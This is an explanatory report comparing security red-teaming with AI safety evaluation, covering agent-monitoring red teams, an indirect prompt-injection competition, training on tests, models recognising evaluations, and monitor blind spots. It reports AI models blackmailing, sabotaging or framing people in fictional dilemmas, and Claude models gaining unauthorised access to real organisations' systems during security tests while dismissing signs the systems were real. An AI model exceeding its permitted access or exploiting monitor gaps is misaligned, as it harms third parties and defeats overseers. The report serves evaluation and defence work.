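Evaluators have also tested working safeguards. In a three-week exercise at OpenAI, Rein of METR and Kaufman of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found gaps in monitoring coverage (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. Rein and Kaufman wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff, and METR published a shorter account more than two months after the exercise ended. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected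 its production safeguards, but METR had not checked this when it published its account (Reuters, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, 2026). CISA's red team, by comparison, could see directly whether the water organisation's SOC had cut off its access.

An earlier exercise at Anthropic followed a similar pattern. METR (2026) wrote in March that Anthropic had received a 26-page report and that some METR staff had received a redacted version. More detailed findings followed in May.

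### How much weight this evidence can bear

Red-team exercises in working organisations provide the most realistic evidence in the security record, because the settings, the missing installations and the tired analysts are real. They can also find causes of failure that no product test could, such as a server whose owner nobody knows, because nobody designing a laboratory network would think to include one.

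The AI exercises have so far copied only part of this. Rein and Kaufman interviewed about a dozen OpenAI researchers and engineers, including people who work on monitoring and security. Interviews are a good way to learn how a system works, but the people interviewed then know about the exercise. The exercise can show whether a monitor covers an agent's actions, but it is weak evidence of how fast a reviewer would react to an unexpected alert during normal work.

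Embedded evaluations are also hard to compare. MITRE tests every product against the same attack, whereas each embedded evaluator has a different scope, length of stay and level of access. If Apollo Research finds more problems at OpenAI than METR finds at Anthropic, OpenAI could be less safe, Apollo Research could have looked harder, or the two could have looked for different things. METR's report on four companies comes closest to a common test, though each company had a say in what METR could disclose. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to pay for their work.

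All of this evidence depends on the host's consent. Security vendors also choose whether to enter MITRE's tests, but a vendor that enters cannot choose the attack. An AI company can negotiate the scope, approve the evaluator's staff and decline to renew an arrangement that becomes embarrassing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. CISA can make organisations more willing to consent by leaving their names out of its reports. Leaving out names would do little for AI companies, because there are so few leading ones that readers could often guess which one a report described. The rule for European banks suggests another solution, in which an authority requires the test and receives the full result, while the public gets a shorter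 version.

An AI company that wanted to test its staff as well as its monitor could adopt CISA's practice of using trusted agents. A few senior people would know that an AI agent would carry out a harmless imitation of a forbidden action at some point in the next three months, but the reviewers would not. The evaluator would record whether the monitor raised an alert, how long it took someone to open it, whether that person could stop the AI agent without asking permission, and what the AI agent could have done in the meantime. One exercise would reveal little about the failure rate, but the company could repeat it at different hours and with different teams, and even one unopened alert would be strong evidence of a problem.

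## Red-team studies of AI systems

AI researchers have now run enough tests to check several lessons from security product testing directly. Few of their studies are strictly control evaluations. Most measure how well a model resists outside attackers, how it behaves in a dilemma or how reliably it answers questions. But the researchers, like testers of security products, had to decide what to attack, what to publish, how to guard against tuning and what to count.

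### Scenarios without a known attacker

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out by October 2024. The team first works out what harm a product could do where people will use it, then looks for ways someone could cause that harm, whereas MITRE picks a hacking group and copies what the group did. The same language model can do far more damage summarising patient records than helping with a short story, so Microsoft's team cannot choose its tests by looking at the model alone.

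The team describes each case by its system, actor, methods, weakness and impact. Where it can, it links the methods to ATT&CK or to ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The vocabulary of security testing therefore carries over well to AI systems. However, the "actor" in these cases is a person, either an attacker or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. In a control evaluation, the system is also the actor, and few records exist of what such an actor does.

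Two of the team's findings agree with the security record. Simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and the most effective attacks usually combined several weaknesses, including some in the ordinary software around the model. A red team that examines only the model would miss the software weaknesses. The team also advises against spending time on attacks that a model is too weak to be vulnerable to. That is sensible for a small model, but a control evaluator who leaves out an attack because the agent is too weak to carry it out would have to reconsider it for every new model. The paper describes the team's experience but gives no failure rates, so readers can't tell whether starting from impacts finds more problems than emulation would.

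A red team's software also limits what it can find. CSET examined 23 tools, 18 of which can run tests on an AI system directly. Some, such as NVIDIA's Garak, come with a fixed set of prompts, while others, such as UK AISI's Inspect, run tests that users write themselves. A tool designed to test whether outsiders can trick an office assistant into leaking data cannot fully represent the risk that the assistant will destroy the company's infrastructure on its own, which is the kind of risk AI control addresses. More than half of the tools used an AI model to score the results. CSET found nothing in their documentation about how reliable those scores were, and no built-in way for people to score the results instead. MITRE's labels have faults too, but vendors and buyers can read the criteria and dispute a result.

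In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend starting from the decision that an evaluation's result will inform. The next table shows their running example alongside an invented one for AI control.

| Step | Example in the paper | Possible counterpart in AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to allow the deployment of an AI system | Whether to let an AI agent change a company's software without human review |
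| Threat and scenario | Software developers at a power company or similar organisation use the system to attack their employer | The agent loosens a security setting while fixing a bug |
| Critical capability | Moving between machines in the network while still able to run malicious code | Making the change without anyone stopping it |
| Threshold | Standard security products would probably not detect the attack | The agent succeeds in more than one attempt in 100 |

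The threshold in the paper's example depends on what standard security products detect, and MITRE's results show how much detection varies by product and procedure. An evaluator who tried the attack against only one product could easily set the threshold too high or too low.

Gekker and colleagues want evaluators to agree on thresholds while designing an evaluation, because a dispute then does less damage than one over a finished result. Their advice supports the lesson from vendors who chose their favourite figure after seeing the data, and it goes further than MITRE, which leaves every buyer to work out what decision the results can support. The advice comes from practitioners' experience, and Gekker and colleagues say experiments to validate it would be valuable.

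### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

MITRE's red team follows a script, but a real intruder who fails will try something else. An adaptive attacker is a red team that, like a real intruder, studies the defence and changes its attack in response.

The best public evidence on adaptive attackers comes from a three-week competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. UK AISI and several AI developers sponsored it, and CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards agency NIST, helped analyse the data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports the results. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent acts against its user. The competition had 41 scenarios for agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer. To succeed,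 participants usually had to get the agent to take a specified harmful action and keep its final message from revealing what had happened.

Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and could try as often as they liked before submitting an attempt for scoring. They didn't know which model they were attacking. After the organisers removed duplicates, 464 people had made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. All 13 models failed at least once. The table shows the most and least robust. Its last column is calculated from the success rate, assuming that every attempt has the same independent chance of success.

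| Model | Attempts | Success rate | Scenarios with at least one success | Chance of a success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 12,000 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 19,600 | 8.5% | 37 of 37 | Over 99.9% |

The assumption is crude because Claude Opus 4.5 withstood every attack in 24 scenarios. All its failures were in the other 13, and an attacker who found one of those scenarios would do better than the average suggests. Successes also kept rising roughly in line with attempts until the end, whereas the curves would have flattened if participants had been running out of ideas. The organisers would probably have found more successful attacks by running the competition for longer.

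The researchers later reran a sample of 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker target, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester who used only those attacks would have given Claude Opus 4.5 a perfect score, although participants who attacked it directly succeeded in more than a third of the scenarios.

When every attack on a list fails, the result supports only a narrow claim. If 300 attacks drawn at random from a larger collection all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the attacks in that collection would succeed. But an adaptive attacker doesn't choose at random from that collection. They discard what fails, build on what nearly works, and may need only one success. The success rate of the best attack that someone can find is therefore what matters, and 300 failures of other attacks are little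 evidence about it.

The competition supports the objection that emulation is based on past attacks, and it reduces the value of MITRE's greatest strength, repeatability. A fixed list of attacks is still useful for comparing systems fairly, or for checking that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness. Competitions are less fair because participants can put more effort into one model than another, and a few skilled people have a large influence on the totals. Most models in this one had 130 to 160 attackers, and the researchers found no clear link between how many people attacked a model and how often the attacks succeeded.

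Testers who need a fixed list of attacks can make it harder to pass by choosing attacks that beat the best-defended system. The 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also notes that attacks that succeeded against robust models tended to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. Passing such a list still does not establish a limit on what a new attacker could do.

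Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, because real attackers would know less about the conversation. This holds for attackers of similar skill, but a better-funded team might do better, so the results are also a lower bound of the kind Casper and Mindermann describe.

The participants also faced no penalty for failing. An AI agent working against its developers might lose access after one failed attempt, and then the success rate per attempt would be close to the right measure. If nobody noticed its failures, it could keep trying, and even a 0.5% success rate would offer little protection. A control evaluation therefore has to record both how many attempts succeed and whether anyone notices the failures.

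The published figures describe models from 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan had held the competition five more times in 2026 by August. The organisers plan to use new scenarios and current models in each round, which keeps the test relevant but makes the rounds hard to compare, as with MITRE's rounds. They released the test environment but withheld most of the attacks. Developers received the attacks on their own models, and UK AISI and CAISI received the full data. This is a reasonable compromise between secrecy and outside checking, but developers can train on the attacks they receive, so a good score on those attacks in a later round would mean little.

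### Training on the test

The security record contains clear cases of tuning but no experiment that measures its effect. Anthropic has run such an experiment on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each copy misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas, in which a model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table gives sizes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

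| Additional training | Size | Misbehaviour in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model also reasons well about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice | 3 million tokens | About the same as with the larger set |

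The last two models look equal in the last column, but they differed on a separate set of automated audits that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. On those audits, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour, and the model trained to give advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without much reducing it.

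Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same pattern. Anthropic had trained it on such dilemmas, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which lacked that training.

This is the strongest evidence for the lesson about tuning, because the researchers started from the same model each time and changed only the training. Testing a security product on held-out procedures would reveal the same kind of gap as the one between the test and the audits.

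General fixes tend to cost security vendors more than narrow ones, but in these experiments the broad training did as well on the test itself as the narrow training, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. If this holds elsewhere, AI developers have less excuse for training on test cases. It may not, since the experiments mostly used one company's small and medium-sized models, and the researchers don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

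The separate audits will also lose some of their value if Anthropic uses them repeatedly to choose between training methods. A developer that tries 50 data sets and keeps the one with the best audit result has begun to tune to the audit, even if no audit question appears in the training data. An outside evaluator can reduce this problem by withholding the results of some tests until the developer has finished training.

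### Models that recognise a test

Keeping a test secret prevents the developer from preparing for it, but the model may still notice that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites evidence that leading models can tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. The paper distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on that recognition. An evaluator who reads a model's written reasoning can directly observe only whether the model mentions the test.

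How often models mention being tested is a poor guide to how often they recognize it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that leading models very rarely mentioned being tested in its evaluations, but treats that rate as a lower bound on how often they recognized it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six openly available models and found that what they represent about being tested can differ from what they write. In one model family, the researchers found signs of this awareness even in a model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

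Studies differ on how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in some cases more likely to misbehave when researchers suppressed this awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another, on openly available reasoning models, that found small effects at most. Evaluators therefore can't correct for awareness by adjusting every result by the same amount.

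A model that recognises a test from its contents, such as emails from supposed colleagues that read as if a machine had written them, poses a different problem from a vendor that knows MITRE's plan. Keeping the plan secret doesn't help, and neither does testing a customer's copy of the model, which would recognise the contents too. The evaluator has to make the test more realistic, perhaps by building it from records of real work, as Gray Swan did for its coding scenarios.

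In a control evaluation, the model playing the attacker may recognise the test and hold back. MITRE's red team also knows it is taking part in a test, but it follows a script and has no reason to hold back.

A model that has learned about evaluations from its training data is the closest parallel to a vendor with advance notice of a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a finding that such knowledge may make a model behave more safely even if it never mentions a test. AI evaluators still need the secrecy used in security tests, but secrecy is not enough, because a secret test can produce misleading results if the model can detect that the test is artificial.

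### What an average hides

A monitor that is right 98% of the time may still be wrong every time about one kind of attack. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) show how far average accuracy can differ from consistency, using questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions and put each question to 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. If each question were asked four times, the researchers estimated that these five models would get all 16 answers right for an average of 86% of the groups.

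Small differences between models on a single try became large when the models had to get all 16 tries right. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on the first measure and by 29.4 points on the second.

GPT-6.2 Astra's answers were correct 97.8% of the time on average. If each answer independently had that chance of being correct, the model would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time (0.978^16). It actually did so 92.4% of the time, because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions that it almost always got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and the rest from questions it failed only sometimes.

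Against an attacker who knows the monitor, always missing one kind of action is worse than missing the same share of actions at random. Suppose monitor A misses 2% of hostile actions at random, whatever their kind. Monitor B misses every action of one kind, which makes up 2% of the test, and catches everything else. Both catch 98%, and an attacker who knows neither monitor and picks an action at random has a 2% chance against each. An attacker who knows which kind B misses succeeds every time, while one who knows everything about A still has a 2% chance. Evaluators can tell these monitors apart only by running each attack several times and reporting the results by attack. In MITRE's rounds, the red team goes through the scenario once before any retests, so evaluators cannot tell from the results whether a miss was due to chance or would happen every time.

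Averages can also hide weak subjects. On the stricter measure, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% overall, but 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks and 69.9% on visual ones. These results support the lesson from security product tests that equal totals can hide very different misses.

These results do not measure everyday reliability, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. The 86% figure is not a true worst case either, because nobody chose the questions to exploit a particular model's weakness. An attacker who knew about Gemini 4 Carbon's weakness with pictures would target it. The standard is also strict for people. Individuals answered about 91% of a sample of the questions correctly, and the researchers did not test whether anyone could answer 16 in a row correctly.

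### Results that readers cannot compare

Readers can compare products within each of MITRE's rounds, but results across AI evaluation as a whole are harder to compare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting that another team would need to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length. Results from tests of AI agents never included a description of the agent's plan and limits.

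Outside checks were also rare. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' threshold of 5%. A reader with a single score therefore often can't tell whether another tester would have got a similar one. The figure doesn't show that half of all published scores are wrong, because cases with several reports are unusual and the threshold doesn't account for chance variation.

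Where both a developer and an outsider had reported results, the outsiders disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers disclosed none. Developers may have recorded the settings, but readers cannot use them if they are unpublished. This supports the lesson from security vendors that a system's developer should not be the only source for its score.

Like MITRE, Reuel and colleagues assign no grades or rankings. But their system helps readers more, because it shows what is missing from each result and puts a plain-language summary beside the technical detail. A regulator might read that nobody documented how the model was prompted, while a researcher would see which settings were missing. MITRE could have attached a similar note to every claim of 100% detection, stating what was counted and how many configuration changes were made. Such notes make a flattering figure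 harder to misuse, although they don't settle whether a system is good enough.

### Tests that reached real systems

MITRE's red team attacks computers that MITRE has set up for testing, and people decide what the malware does. An AI agent chooses its own actions, so a mistake in the set-up can turn an exercise into a real attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in records that its first search had missed.

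In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment. The same outside partner had built all four test environments. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later concluded that the models had also explained away evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

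Its audits before release had given no warning of behaviour this severe. None of them had included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. This supports the main objection to emulation, that testers cannot learn how a system handles conditions they never thought to include.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the situation. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model had expressed a belief that the situation was at least partly fake. Because the situation was simulated, the experiment cannot show how often the models would act this way if they believed everything was real. Recognising a test can evidently make a model look more dangerous as well as safer, whereas a vendor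 that recognises a test has a reason only to improve its score.

Anthropic also checked whether its safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. This check resembles an adversary emulation because the attacks had actually happened. Classifiers that block hacking requests would have stopped all three, but they reacted to the opening instructions, which described an offensive exercise, so they would have stopped a legitimate exercise too. Anthropic does not use these classifiers in security tests because they flag so much. The result supports the lesson that a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

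Another safeguard, which blocks individual dangerous actions, would have blocked 66%, 55% and 7% of the actions in the three incidents. As in MITRE's protection tests, the share of blocked actions doesn't determine the outcome. In a limited number of reruns, one model usually abandoned its attack on the real target after a block, while another often tried again. A monitor that reviews activity afterwards would probably have missed the most serious incident. Anthropic's newest blocking monitors reliably catch all of these cases, but the company built them after the incidents, so their success is more like a detection after a configuration change than one at the first attempt.

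Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks outside testers to add several more. By default, tests should run in an isolated environment without internet access, and testers should verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to break out beforehand, under close human supervision. During the test, a monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

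Security testers already follow some of this advice. MITRE uses isolated networks, and a European bank's control team can halt an exercise that endangers customers. Two of Anthropic's other recommendations matter mainly when the attacker is an AI agent rather than a script. Anthropic advises testers to confirm that the task has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the permitted scope. It also advises them to tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no access. If the model then finds that it does have access, it has a reason to doubt that anything else it sees is real.

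Containment limits what a test can show. Gekker and colleagues point out that a test without internet access is less realistic, because real attackers normally have it. If a monitor ends the run at the first violation, evaluators don't learn what the model would have done next. An early block in a protection test causes the same problem. Evaluators can let the attack continue only if everything the agent can reach is simulated or expendable.

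The risk is greater in a control evaluation because the red team instructs or trains its proxy to attack. The purpose of the evaluation is to find out whether the monitor fails, so the evaluators need a separate safeguard that can stop the agent even if the monitor misses every attack.
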